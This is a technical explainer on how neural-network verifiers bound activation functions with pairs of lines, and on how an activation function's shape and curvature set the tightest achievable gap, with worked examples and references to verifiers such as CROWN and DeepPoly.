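# How the shape of an activation function determines the tightness of bounds in neural-network verification

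## How verifiers replace activation functions with straight lines

Neural-network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network has a desired property on every input in a given range. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed curve called the activation function. Weighted sums are easy to bound exactly, but the curves are harder, so the fastest verifiers enclose each curve between two straight lines, one above and one below. Every other step is exact, apart from rounding. The looseness in the final bounds therefore comes from the gap between the lines, and how small that gap can be depends on the curve's shape.

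### What has to be proved

Nobody can write down a formula for "this picture shows a cat", so verifiers check narrower properties. According to Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, the most-studied one is robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the network's answer. Suppose an image classifier assigns a picture x₀ to class k. It is robust around x₀ if class k still scores higher than every other class whenever each pixel changes by at most ε. There are too many such pictures to test one by one. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, note that even with only two allowed values per pixel, a 784-pixel image gives 2⁷⁸⁴ pictures.

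The claim is easier to handle as an optimisation problem. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, write the property as a linear inequality on the outputs and look for the largest violation, v*, that any allowed input can cause. If v* is zero or less, the property holds. A verifier that cannot compute v* can still compute an upper bound on it, and if that bound is zero or less, the property is proved. If the bound is positive, the result is inconclusive because the property may be false or the bound may be too loose.

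Computing v* exactly is hard, even for networks that use the ReLU, max(0, x), which outputs zero for negative inputs and copies positive ones. Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and v* is easy to compute, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ such patterns. *Reluplex* (2017) includes a proof that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. The Reluplex algorithm delays splitting into cases for as long as it can, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that it can often deduce that a given ReLU must be on or must be off. Reluplex was able to prove properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, but it was slow. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation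 Functions*, put the time for a single input to a network of that size at up to several hours.

For smooth curves, an exact algorithm may not even exist. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac and Zohar, 2023) shows that deciding such questions for sigmoid and tanh networks is equivalent to an open problem of the logician Alfred Tarski about the real numbers with exponentiation. *Verisig* (2018) proves that the sigmoid case is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. For networks with a single hidden layer, it proves decidability without the conjecture, under mild assumptions on the weights.

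### Two lines per neuron

The number that enters a neuron's activation function is its pre-activation. A verifier rarely knows this number, but it can know a range that the number never leaves while the input stays in its box. That range is the pre-activation interval [l, u], with width w = u − l and midpoint c. A linear relaxation of the activation function f is a pair of lines that satisfies

a_L·z + b_L ≤ f(z) ≤ a_U·z + b_U for every z in [l, u].

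A bound is sound if no allowed input violates it. The lines that bound an activation function only have to be sound on the interval [l, u]. Outside it they may cross the curve, which is why a narrower interval leaves room for closer lines. A flat line far above the function can be sound but loose. In *LinSyn*, Paulsen and Wang (2022) therefore also ask for tightness, which they measure by the area under each line, or the volume when there are several inputs.

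The ReLU equals z on the interval if l ≥ 0 and zero if u ≤ 0, so in both cases the upper and lower lines can match it exactly. If the interval straddles zero, no pair of lines matches the function exactly. The best upper line is then the chord between the end points, u(z − l)/(u − l), and any line a·z with a between 0 and 1 is a sound lower bound. The two lines enclose an area of ½·u·(u − l) if a = 0 and ½·(−l)·(u − l) if a = 1, and a simple rule is to choose whichever of these two values of a gives the smaller area.

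Together, the two lower lines and the chord form a triangle, the tightest convex region around the ReLU. Singh and colleagues keep only one lower line because, with both, the calculation would have to try every combination at each layer, and a sum with p positive weights would turn into 2ᵖ separate lower bounds. With one line above and one below, each bound remains a single expression.

Zhang and colleagues introduced this method in CROWN in December 2018, and Singh and colleagues did so in DeepPoly in January 2019. An earlier method for ReLU networks, Fast-Lin, required the upper and lower lines to be parallel. CROWN let the slopes differ and chose the lower line by the area rule above, which let it certify perturbations up to 26% larger. It handled a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Both papers also gave lines for sigmoid and tanh. According to Kern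 and colleagues, α-CROWN, a descendant of this method, is the basis of the verifier that won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

### Back-substitution

Lines around single neurons are not yet a bound on the network. The step from one to the other is back-substitution, which replaces each neuron by its lines, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. To bound some output quantity from above:

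1. Write the quantity as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each of those outputs by one of its two lines. Where the weight is positive, use the upper line. Where the weight is negative, use the lower line.
3. The expression now contains only pre-activations. Each pre-activation is itself a weighted sum of the layer before, so put that sum in and collect terms. This step is exact.
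4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Maximise the resulting linear expression over the input box, by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes its term largest.

The sign rule in step 2 is needed because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. Suppose a neuron's output h lies between 1 and 3 and enters the sum as −2h. The largest value of −2h is −2, at h = 1. An upper bound on −2h therefore requires a lower bound on h, which the lower line provides. For a lower bound, the choice of lines is reversed. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) states this version of the rule, with the lower line used for a weight of zero or more and the upper line for a negative one. The sign that matters is that of the accumulated coefficient at that point in the calculation, not of the original weight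 in the network, so the same neuron can contribute its upper line to one bound and its lower line to another.

Step 5 has a closed form. If the final expression is A·x + b and the inputs lie within distance ε of x₀ in the ℓₚ norm, the maximum is A·x₀ + ε‖A‖_q + b, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. When each pixel can change by up to ε independently, ‖A‖_q is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) uses this formula for networks that encode data for transmission over a noisy channel.

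The lines in step 2 require pre-activation intervals, which come from the same procedure. A verifier starts with the first layer, where the pre-activations depend directly on the inputs, and works forward. For each neuron, it runs back-substitution once for an upper bound and once for a lower bound, then draws the lines. Zhang and colleagues give the total as on the order of m²n³ operations for m layers of n neurons, which is polynomial, whereas the exact methods take exponential time. Looseness can compound, because loose lines in an early layer tend to widen the intervals in the next, which makes the lines there looser too.

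### A small network with numbers

Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1, and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each. The first layer computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

so both pre-activation intervals are [−2, 2]. Write h₁ and h₂ for the ReLU outputs. The chord gives h₁ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 1 and h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 1. The two candidate lower lines tie on area here, and they take the flat one: h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0.

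The second layer computes z₃ = h₁ + h₂ and z₄ = h₁ − h₂. For z₃, both weights are positive, so the upper bound uses both upper lines:

z₃ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

and the lower bound is 0. For z₄ the sign rule matters. From above, h₁ takes its upper line and h₂ its lower one, so z₄ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 1 = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 2. From below the roles swap, and z₄ ≥ −(0.5z₂ + 1) ≥ −2. Since z₃ is never negative, its ReLU output h₃ equals z₃ exactly. The other output, h₄, again needs lines: 0 ≤ h₄ ≤ 0.5z₄ + 1.

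The network's two scores are y₁ = h₃ + h₄ + 1 and y₂ = h₄, and the property to prove is that y₁ always exceeds y₂. Bounding the scores separately gives [1, 5.5] for y₁ and [0, 2] for y₂. Subtracting these ranges gives [−1, 5.5] for the difference, so the proof fails. This subtraction doesn't account for the fact that a larger h₄ raises both scores. Back-substitution on the difference cancels h₄, leaving y₁ − y₂ = h₃ + 1 = z₃ + 1, which lies in [1, 4], so the property holds.

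The lines did not cause that failure, but a loose line can cause one in the same network. The claim that z₃ stays below 3.5 is true, since z₃ never exceeds 2. The chords give z₃ ≤ 3, which proves the claim. Replacing each chord with a flat line at height 2 is still sound, because the ReLU never exceeds 2 on [−2, 2], but the bound becomes z₃ ≤ 2 + 2 = 4, which is too loose to prove the claim.

Even the chords can't prove the tighter claim z₃ < 2.5, which is also true, because they give an upper bound of 3. No other single upper line per neuron would give a bound below 3 either. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both pre-activations equal 1, where the chord is 1.5 and the ReLU is 1. This excess of 0.5 per neuron accounts for the whole difference between the bound of 3 and the true maximum of 2. Better lines can fix the flat-line failure but not this one, which comes from the shape of the ReLU over that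 interval.

### The activation functions and their critical points

Early work mostly dealt with ReLU networks, but newer networks use more varied functions. Kern and colleagues cite GELU in GPT, BERT and Vision Transformers, and Swish and its variants in LLaMA. A verifier that lacks lines for such a function can break it into simpler operations, but the resulting bounds can be loose. Paulsen and Wang give the example of Swish, x·σ(x), on the interval [−1.5, 5.5]. A tool called AutoLiRPA bounds the sigmoid first and then the product, which gives a lower line of roughly −0.15x − 0.495. At x = 5.5 that line is at −1.32, while the function is at about 5.48. Once the sigmoid has been replaced by a pair of lines, the calculation no longer fully uses the fact that both factors depend on the same x.

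The shape of the whole function matters, and a few kinds of point, including turning points and inflection points, describe most of it. At a turning point, the slope f′ is zero and the function changes between rising and falling. At an inflection point, the second derivative f″ changes sign, so the function changes between convex (bending upward, like a bowl) and concave (bending downward).

| Function | Formula | Turning points | Inflection points |
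| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | max(0, x) | none (flat for x < 0, kink at 0) | none |
| Softplus | ln(1 + eˣ) | none | none |
| Sigmoid, σ | 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | none | 0 |
| Tanh | (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) | none | 0 |
| GELU | x·Φ(x), Φ the normal distribution function | −0.752 | ±√2 ≈ ±1.414 |
| Swish | x·σ(x) | −1.278 | ±2.399 |
| Mish | x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)) | −1.192 | −2.256 and 1.491 |
| LiSHT | x·tanh x | 0 | ±1.200 |
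| LogLog | 1 − exp(−eˣ) | none | 0 |
| AtanSq | arctan²x − x | none | ±0.765 |
| Sine | sin x | π/2 + kπ, k any integer | kπ, k any integer |

The decimals are rounded solutions of f′(x) = 0 and f″(x) = 0. The second equation is simple for some functions. GELU's f″ is the normal density times (2 − x²), so its inflection points are at ±√2, and LiSHT's inflection points solve x·tanh x = 1. AtanSq decreases everywhere, although its squared term may suggest a valley. Its slope is 2·arctan(x)/(1 + x²) − 1, and the fraction never exceeds about 0.82, so the slope is always negative.

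The third kind is the tangency point. If a verifier has chosen a slope m for its line, the tangency points are the points inside the interval where f′ = m. The lowest line of that slope that clears the curve touches it at a tangency point, a kink or an end of the interval. Kern and colleagues call tangency points "critical points". The term is correct, because they are critical points of f(x) − mx, but it can be confusing, because most readers of a calculus textbook would expect it to mean the turning points of f. Inflection points are also critical in a looser sense, since they determine which rule for drawing lines applies. For instance, DeepPoly's rule for S-shaped functions requires the curve to change from convex to concave exactly at zero.

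A function's turning points and inflection points are fixed, but its tangency points also depend on the slope chosen for the line. The sigmoid has no turning points and one inflection point. For a slope of 0.1, it has two tangency points, at about ±2.06. At a slope of 0.25 they merge into one at zero, and for steeper slopes there are none, so the bounding line can touch the curve only at the ends of the interval.

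## Measuring the gap between the lines and the function

Nearly every neuron allows infinitely many sound pairs of lines, so a verifier needs a rule for choosing one. Paulsen and Wang say the ideal rule would make the whole analysis as precise as possible, for instance by giving the narrowest interval at the network's output. Such a rule has to account for every neuron at once. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes that finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem, so most methods judge the lines one neuron at a time instead.

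### The enclosed area

The usual measure of tightness for one neuron is the area between its two lines over the pre-activation interval. Write g_U for the upper line and g_L for the lower one. The enclosed area is

A = ∫ (g_U(z) − g_L(z)) dz, taken from l to u.

The region has straight edges, so its area is its width times its average height, and its average height is its height in the middle. This gives

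A = w · (g_U(c) − g_L(c)).

As long as each line remains sound, the area depends only on its height at the midpoint c, not on its slope. If a line pivots about its point at c, it moves away from the curve on one side and towards it by the same total amount on the other.

The two lines can also be chosen separately. The area between the upper line and the curve is w·g_U(c) minus the integral of f. That integral is the same for every choice of line, so minimising the area under the upper line also minimises the area between the line and the curve. Paulsen and Wang tried both versions in their tool and got almost identical results, as expected.

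### The upper and lower envelopes

The upper envelope of f, E_U, determines how low a sound upper line can be at the midpoint. It is the smallest concave function that lies on or above f over the interval. The lower envelope, E_L, is the largest convex function that lies on or below f over the interval.

The upper envelope of the function between l and u has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the graph from one end to the other. The string lies on the curve in some places and cuts straight across the hollows in others. A string pulled tight from below gives the lower envelope.

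The function z³ on [−1, 1] is a good example to draw because the numbers come out exactly. The curve rises from (−1, −1), levels off at the origin and climbs to (1, 1). It is concave on the left half and convex on the right.

- The upper string follows the curve from −1 to −0.5, then leaves it and runs straight to (1, 1) along the line 0.75z + 0.25. The curve's slope at −0.5 is 3·(−0.5)² = 0.75, so the string leaves without a corner.
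- The lower string runs straight from (−1, −1) along 0.75z − 0.25 until it meets the curve at 0.5, and follows the curve from there.

At the midpoint, z = 0, the strings are at 0.25 and −0.25. The curve passes between them at 0 and touches neither.

### Why only the midpoint matters

In *SOL*, Biktairov and Deshmukh (2023) proved that, for every function with an upper envelope of this kind, a sound upper line leaves the least possible area between itself and the function exactly when it meets the envelope at the midpoint, so that g_U(c) = E_U(c).

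1. **Only the height at c counts.** The area between the line and the curve is w·g_U(c) minus a constant, as shown above. The task is to make g_U(c) as small as soundness allows.
2. **No sound line passes below the envelope.** Suppose g_U is sound, and at each z take the smaller of g_U(z) and E_U(z). The result is still concave, because a straight line counts as concave and the minimum of two concave functions is concave. It also still lies on or above f. But E_U is the smallest function with those two properties, so the result can't be below E_U anywhere. Hence g_U is at least E_U throughout, and in particular g_U(c) ≥ E_U(c).
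3. **Some sound line reaches the envelope at c.** At any point inside the interval, a concave function has a line that touches it there and never drops below it elsewhere. Draw this line at c. It lies above the envelope, and therefore above f, and its height at c is exactly E_U(c).

The least possible height is therefore E_U(c), and a line that is any higher at c encloses more area.

For the lower line, turn the function upside down and repeat the argument. The best lower line meets the lower envelope at c. Putting the two together, the smallest area that any sound pair of lines can enclose is w·G, where

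G = E_U(c) − E_L(c)

is the midpoint gap. For z³ on [−1, 1], G is 0.5 and the least area is 2 · 0.5 = 1.

If the envelope is smooth at c, its tangent there is the only line that achieves the minimum, but if it has a corner at c, several lines do. The theorem also holds for functions of several inputs, with the centre of mass of the input region in place of the midpoint. Biktairov and Deshmukh give an algorithm that aims for this minimum and finds near-optimal lines by sampling the function.

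An earlier result turns out to be a special case. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, had already defined the "optimal" upper line for S-shaped functions as the one with the least area. They showed that, when the chord between the end points is not sound, the best line is the tangent at

(u² − l²) / (2(u − l)),

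provided that this tangent is sound. The fraction simplifies to (u + l)/2, which is the midpoint. They reached it by calculus. If the upper line is the tangent at t, the area changes with t at the rate w·f″(t)·(c − t), which is zero at t = c.

### The midpoint gap of the ReLU and of a parabola

On [−1, 1], the ReLU's upper envelope is the chord from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), which is 0.5 at z = 0. The ReLU is convex, so it is its own lower envelope, which is 0 at z = 0. Therefore G = 0.5 and the least area is 1. The lower envelope has a corner at the midpoint, so every lower line a·z with a between 0 and 1 gives the same area. The two candidate lower lines tied in the same way on [−2, 2] in the previous section's small network.

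On [−1, 3], the midpoint is 1, where the chord from (−1, 0) to (3, 3) is at 1.5 and the ReLU is at 1, so G is again 0.5. The least area doubles to 2 only because the interval is twice as wide. The ReLU's corner is no longer at the midpoint, so the best lower line is now g_L(z) = z alone.

For a ReLU whose interval [l, u] straddles zero, the gap between the envelopes at the midpoint is G = ½·min(−l, u), which is half the distance from the kink at zero to the nearer end. If the nearer end is fixed at −1, G stays at 0.5 as the other end moves from 1 to 100.

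The function z² on [−1, 1] is convex too. Its chord is the flat line at height 1, and its lower envelope is the parabola itself, which is 0 at the midpoint. So G = 1 and the least area is 2. The best lines are horizontal, at heights 1 and 0.

### The largest vertical gap

Some verifiers instead choose each line to minimize its greatest vertical distance from the curve. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) justified the ReLU lines in their verifier, Neurify, this way in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*. Both lines have slope u/(u − l), and neither is ever further than −ul/(u − l) from the ReLU. No upper line can improve on that, because a sound upper line is at least 0 at l and at least u at u, so it must be at least −ul/(u − l) at zero, where the ReLU is 0. They prove the matching claim for the lower line in their appendix.

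The two lines are parallel because the same slope is best for both. For any function and any slope, the two lines of that slope that touch the curve, one from above and one from below, form a strip. The curve's greatest vertical distance from either line equals the strip's vertical thickness, so both distances are smallest at the slope that minimizes this thickness.

The envelopes also determine this thickness. The strip must contain the envelopes, so it is at least as thick as the greatest vertical distance between them. A strip of exactly that thickness exists, because a pair of parallel lines can touch both envelopes where the distance is greatest. The least area therefore depends on the distance between the envelopes at the midpoint, and the smallest worst error depends on the greatest distance. The distance is a concave function that starts and ends at zero, so its value at the midpoint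 is at least half its maximum. The thinnest strip is therefore between G and 2G thick.

| Function and interval | E_U(c) | E_L(c) | Midpoint gap G | Least area w·G | Thinnest strip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU on [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ReLU on [−1, 3] | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| z² on [−1, 1] | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| z³ on [−1, 1] | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

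The two measures disagree only in the second row. The least-area lower line, z, is 1 below the ReLU at z = −1. The parallel lower line, 0.75z, is at most 0.75 below the ReLU, but the parallel pair encloses an area of 3, compared with 2 for the least-area pair.

The gain that CROWN made over Fast-Lin by giving up parallel lines is some evidence that minimising area serves a ReLU verifier better than minimising the worst error. For smooth functions the choice seems to matter less. Where a curve is concave, the upper line with the least area is the tangent at the midpoint, while the one with the smallest worst error is the tangent parallel to the chord. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared VeriNet, which uses the midpoint tangent, with DeepCert, which uses the parallel tangent, on 20 sigmoid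 networks. VeriNet certified the larger average perturbation on 13 networks and DeepCert on 7, and the averages never differed by more than about 3%. VeriNet minimises area only for S-shaped functions and uses Neurify's parallel lines for the ReLU.

### Adding a straight line to the function

If you add any linear term kz + d to a function, its midpoint gap G stays the same. The later sections rely on this property.

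Adding kz + d to f adds kz + d to both of its envelopes. If a concave function lies above f, adding kz + d to it gives a concave function above f(z) + kz + d, and subtracting kz + d reverses this. The concave functions above f therefore correspond one to one with those above the new function. The upper envelope E_U is the smallest concave function above f, so the new upper envelope is E_U(z) + kz + d. The lower envelope shifts by the same amount. The difference between the envelopes is unchanged at every z, so the midpoint gap, the least area and the thickness of the thinnest strip are also unchanged.

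Subtracting 0.75z from the earlier example, z³ on [−1, 1], makes the straight part of the upper envelope flat at height 0.25 and the straight part of the lower envelope flat at −0.25. The new curve rises, falls and rises again, whereas z³ only rises. G is still 0.5, so turning points can't be what makes a function hard to enclose.

Multiplying a function by a positive number s multiplies G by s, and together the two rules connect several of the common activation functions. The leaky ReLU, which has a small slope α for negative inputs instead of zero, equals αz + (1 − α)·max(0, z). Its gap is therefore 1 − α times the ReLU's. Swish and LiSHT are related in a less obvious way:

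z·σ(z) = z/2 + (z/2)·tanh(z/2).

The last term is LiSHT evaluated at z/2, so Swish on [l, u] has exactly the same midpoint gap as LiSHT on [l/2, u/2]. For instance, G = tanh 1 ≈ 0.762 for both Swish on [−2, 2] and LiSHT on [−1, 1]. The same scaling explains why Swish's inflection points, ±2.399, are twice LiSHT's.

### What the area leaves out

The integral weights every pre-activation in the interval equally, but the proof doesn't require this. With a different weighting, the best line would touch the envelope at the weighted average of the pre-activations instead of at c. The midpoint is the right place only if all pre-activations matter equally, which they usually don't in a verification problem. The last step of back-substitution sets each network input to one end of its range, which often pushes a pre-activation towards one end of its interval.

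Zhang, Wu and colleagues give an example with two sigmoid neurons, both with the interval [−2, 2]. The least-area lines have slope 0.204 and are about 0.055 apart, so they enclose an area of roughly 0.22 per neuron. If the upper line is instead the tangent at z = 2 and the lower line is the tangent at z = −2, the lines are about 0.34 apart and enclose roughly 1.37, six times as much. The verifier has to prove that the difference between two output scores is always positive. Its lower bound on that difference is −0.079 with the least-area lines, so the proof fails, and 0.177 with the tangents, so the proof succeeds. At z = 2, the upper tangent equals the sigmoid's value of 0.881, while the least-area upper line is at 0.935.

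The area also doesn't depend on the layers that follow. Loose lines do little harm on a neuron whose output has a coefficient of 0.01 in the final expression, but they may ruin the bound if the coefficient is 10. If the coefficient is positive, an upper bound on the network's output uses only the upper line, so the area below the curve doesn't affect that substitution. König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, searched for tangent points that directly improve the network's output bound, and raised the lower bound by 25% on average over the previous state of the art. This isn't a clean test of the area measure, because CROWN's default rule, which they modified, places tangent points by binary search and doesn't minimise area.

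The area also does not reflect where the pre-activation comes from. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* relaxes a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, using the known range of each term in that sum. The resulting relaxation still covers only a single neuron, but it is significantly tighter than the triangle between the ReLU's envelopes. The triangle alone can be too loose. In the experiments of *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), even the best relaxation that treats each layer separately gave loose bounds on every ReLU network tested.

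Still, lines that leave a small area between them and the function are a good starting point. Biktairov and Deshmukh found that replacing decomposed bounds with near-optimal lines narrowed the output bounds by a factor of two to five. Cutting the permitted excess area from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ made the lines almost exactly optimal but narrowed the output bounds by less than a further 1%. Kern and colleagues begin with slopes that give a small area, then adjust them to improve the bound on the network.

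The envelopes remain useful during that adjustment because they limit which slopes are worth trying. Kern and colleagues prove that if an upper line is steeper than the steepest part of the upper envelope, some other sound line is lower everywhere except possibly at l. A similar result rules out lines shallower than the envelope's shallowest part. For z³ on [−1, 1], this leaves upper lines with slopes between 0.75 and 3. One of their examples, with the LogLog function, has a much narrower range, from 0.0571 to 0.1248.

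## Curvature: why the gap grows with bending and interval width

Two functions with the same second derivative f″ differ only by a straight line, and adding a straight line to a function does not change the midpoint gap G. The gap therefore depends only on f″ and the interval [l, u]. G has an exact formula if the function bends only one way, and a simple upper limit, often much too high, if it bends both ways.

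### Functions that bend one way

Suppose f is convex on the interval, as softplus is everywhere. Then f is its own lower envelope, and its upper envelope is the chord between the end points. The chord's height at the midpoint is the average of the two end values, so

G = (f(l) + f(u))/2 − f(c).

Each end is w/2 away from c. Taylor's theorem gives

f(u) = f(c) + (w/2)·f′(c) + (w²/8)·f″(ξ₁)

f(l) = f(c) − (w/2)·f′(c) + (w²/8)·f″(ξ₂)

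for some ξ₁ in the right half of the interval and some ξ₂ in the left half. In the average of these two lines, the slope terms cancel. What remains, after subtracting f(c), is w²/8 times the average of f″(ξ₁) and f″(ξ₂). If f″ is continuous, it equals that average at some point ξ between them. Hence

G = w²·f″(ξ)/8,

and the least area, w·G, is w³·f″(ξ)/8. The same holds for a concave function with |f″| in place of f″.

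The function z² has f″ = 2 everywhere. On [−1, 1] the formula gives G = 4·2/8 = 1, as in the previous section. On [−2, 2] it gives G = 4, and the least area rises from 2 to 16. Doubling the width quadruples the gap and multiplies the area by eight. If f″ varies, these factors are only approximate, but they become more accurate as the interval narrows around a point where f″ isn't zero.

Interval width matters when a verifier has to prove robustness against larger perturbations. If each input can change by up to ε in either direction, the pre-activation interval of a first-layer neuron has width 2ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Doubling ε doubles that width and so roughly quadruples the gap for a smooth activation function. Intervals in later layers can more than double, because they are computed from the looser bounds of earlier layers.

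Biktairov and Deshmukh use the same quadratic behaviour to make their sampling method sound. Their algorithm compares a line with the curve only at sample points, so it also has to rule out crossings between them. If the slope of f changes at a rate of at most L₂, then within distance δ of a sample point the curve departs from its tangent at that point by at most ½·L₂·δ². This limit helps most near the points where the best line touches the curve, because the line and the tangent have almost the same slope there.

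### Where in the interval the bending happens

The formula with f″(ξ) doesn't say where ξ is. A second version uses the curvature at every point:

G = ½ ∫ (w/2 − |x − c|)·f″(x) dx, taken from l to u.

The formula comes from averaging the Taylor expansions of f(u) and f(l) about c, with each remainder written as an integral. The remainder for f(u) is the integral of (u − x)·f″(x) from c to u, and the remainder for f(l) is the integral of (x − l)·f″(x) from l to c. In both, the factor multiplying f″ is the distance from x to the nearer end of the interval, which equals w/2 − |x − c|.

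The weight on curvature is therefore largest at the midpoint and zero at the endpoints. The middle half of the interval carries 75% of the total weight, and the outermost tenth at each end carries 2%.

On [−1, 1], z⁴ and 2z² both have an average second derivative of 4, but z⁴ is almost flat in the middle and bends mostly near the ends. Its gap is 1, compared with 2 for 2z².

The integral gives the height of the chord above the curve at c. This height equals G only if the function bends in one direction. For z³ on [−1, 1], the upward and downward curvature cancel and the integral is zero, but G is 0.5.

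### Kinks and smooth bends

At a kink, the slope jumps, so all the curvature sits at one point. If the slope jumps up by J at a point k and the function is otherwise straight, the weighted formula becomes

G = ½ · J · (distance from k to the nearer end of the interval).

The ReLU has J = 1 at k = 0, which gives the earlier result ½·min(−l, u). When the kink is in the middle of the interval, the gap is w/4, so it grows in proportion to the width rather than to its square.

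Softplus shows how a smooth bend turns into a kink. With a sharpness setting α, it is ln(1 + e^(αx))/α, and it approaches the ReLU as α grows. Its second derivative peaks at α/4, at x = 0, as Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, note. On an interval [−h, h], the two end values and the midpoint value combine into

G = ln(cosh(αh/2))/α.

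| Interval | Softplus, α = 1 | Softplus, α = 10 | ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [−0.1, 0.1] | 0.00125 | 0.0120 | 0.05 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.120 | 0.431 | 0.5 |
| [−10, 10] | 4.31 | 4.93 | 5 |

The interval in each row is ten times as wide as in the row above, and the ReLU's gap grows tenfold each time. For softplus with α = 1, the gap grows 96-fold in the first step, close to the hundredfold growth of the quadratic law, but only 36-fold in the second. On a wide interval most of the softplus curve is nearly straight, so softplus behaves like a function with a kink.

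The total change in slope explains why. The weight in the integral is never more than w/2, so for any convex function

G ≤ (w/4)·(f′(u) − f′(l)).

The slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1, whatever its sharpness α, so its gap on an interval of width w is always below w/4, the ReLU's gap when the kink is in the middle. Estimating the gap as w²·f″/8 with the peak value of f″ can give a much larger number. For α = 10 on [−1, 1], the peak is 2.5 and the estimate is 1.25, almost three times the true gap of 0.431. For α = 1, the estimate is 0.125, close to the true 0.120, because f″ stays near its peak across the interval.

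A smooth function has a smaller gap than the ReLU if the interval is centred on zero, but this can reverse elsewhere. GELU on [−1, 1] has a gap of 0.341, compared with 0.5 for the ReLU. On [0.5, 1.5], which excludes the kink, the ReLU's gap is zero, but GELU still bends and has a gap of about 0.031 at the midpoint, where its chord is at 0.873 and the curve is at 0.841. (GELU has an inflection point at 1.414, but it is so near the end of the interval that the envelopes at the midpoint are still the chord and the curve.) The activation function that gives the tighter relaxation overall therefore depends partly on how many pre-activation intervals contain zero.

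Because the ReLU's relaxation is exact away from the kink, its error can also be reduced to zero. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that a suitable division of the input region into finitely many parts removes the error of the linear-programming relaxation. With a smooth activation function, some gap remains on every interval where the curve bends, however narrow.

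Low curvature in the activation function doesn't guarantee a network that resists attacks. Yu and colleagues trained image classifiers with softplus, Swish and a third related function at many levels of sharpness, then tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The networks resisted best when the activation function's peak second derivative was between 4 and 10. For softplus, this corresponds to α between 16 and 40, and at α = 16 the gap on [−1, 1] is already 0.457, nearly as large as the ReLU's. The exact range is uncertain because each combination was trained only once. The experiments also measure resistance to particular attacks rather than provable robustness, and a network can do well on one and badly on the other.

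### Functions that bend both ways

Tanh, the sigmoid and GELU bend upward in some places and downward in others. Let M⁺ be the largest value of f″ on the interval, or zero if f″ is never positive. Let M⁻ be the largest value of −f″, or zero if f″ is never negative. Then

G ≤ w²·(M⁺ + M⁻)/8.

The proof adds to f a multiple of the parabola (x − l)(u − x) large enough to cancel all the bending in one direction. The parabola is zero at both ends of the interval, positive in between, and equal to w²/4 at the midpoint. Its second derivative is −2.

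1. **Upper side.** Add (M⁺/2)·(x − l)(u − x) to f. The second derivative of the sum is f″ − M⁺, which is never positive, so the sum is concave. It also lies on or above f, so the upper envelope can't be higher, and E_U(c) ≤ f(c) + w²·M⁺/8.
2. **Lower side.** Subtract (M⁻/2)·(x − l)(u − x) from f. The result is convex and lies on or below f, so E_L(c) ≥ f(c) − w²·M⁻/8.
3. **Both together.** Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives the limit on G.

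Global optimisation, the search for the lowest value of a function with many local minima, uses the same construction under the name αBB, where BB stands for branch and bound. *A Piecewise Convexification Method for Non-Convex Multi-Objective Optimization Programs with Box Constraints* (2022) gives the version for several inputs. It adds one parabola per input, all scaled by a number α (unrelated to the sharpness of softplus). The result is convex if α is at least as large as the strongest downward curvature in any direction, which is the size of the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

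The limit is exact for a parabola but can be far off for other curves, such as tanh. The second derivative of tanh has a maximum absolute value of 0.770, which it reaches at about ±0.66.

| Interval for tanh | True gap G | αBB limit | Limit ÷ G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.0233 | 0.0241 | 1.03 |
| [−0.25, 0.25] | 0.0025 | 0.0288 | 11 |
| [−2, 2] | 0.398 | 3.08 | 7.7 |
| [−10, 10] | 1.31 | 77 | 59 |

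On [0.5, 1], tanh bends only downward and its curvature hardly changes, so the limit is only 3% too high. The interval [−0.25, 0.25] is just as wide, but tanh changes from convex to concave at its midpoint. The limit uses the full value of the strongest curvature on each side, although there is almost no curvature near the midpoint. Close to zero, tanh is approximately z − z³/3, so its gap on a narrow interval centred there is about w³/48, which shrinks faster with width than the quadratic law suggests.

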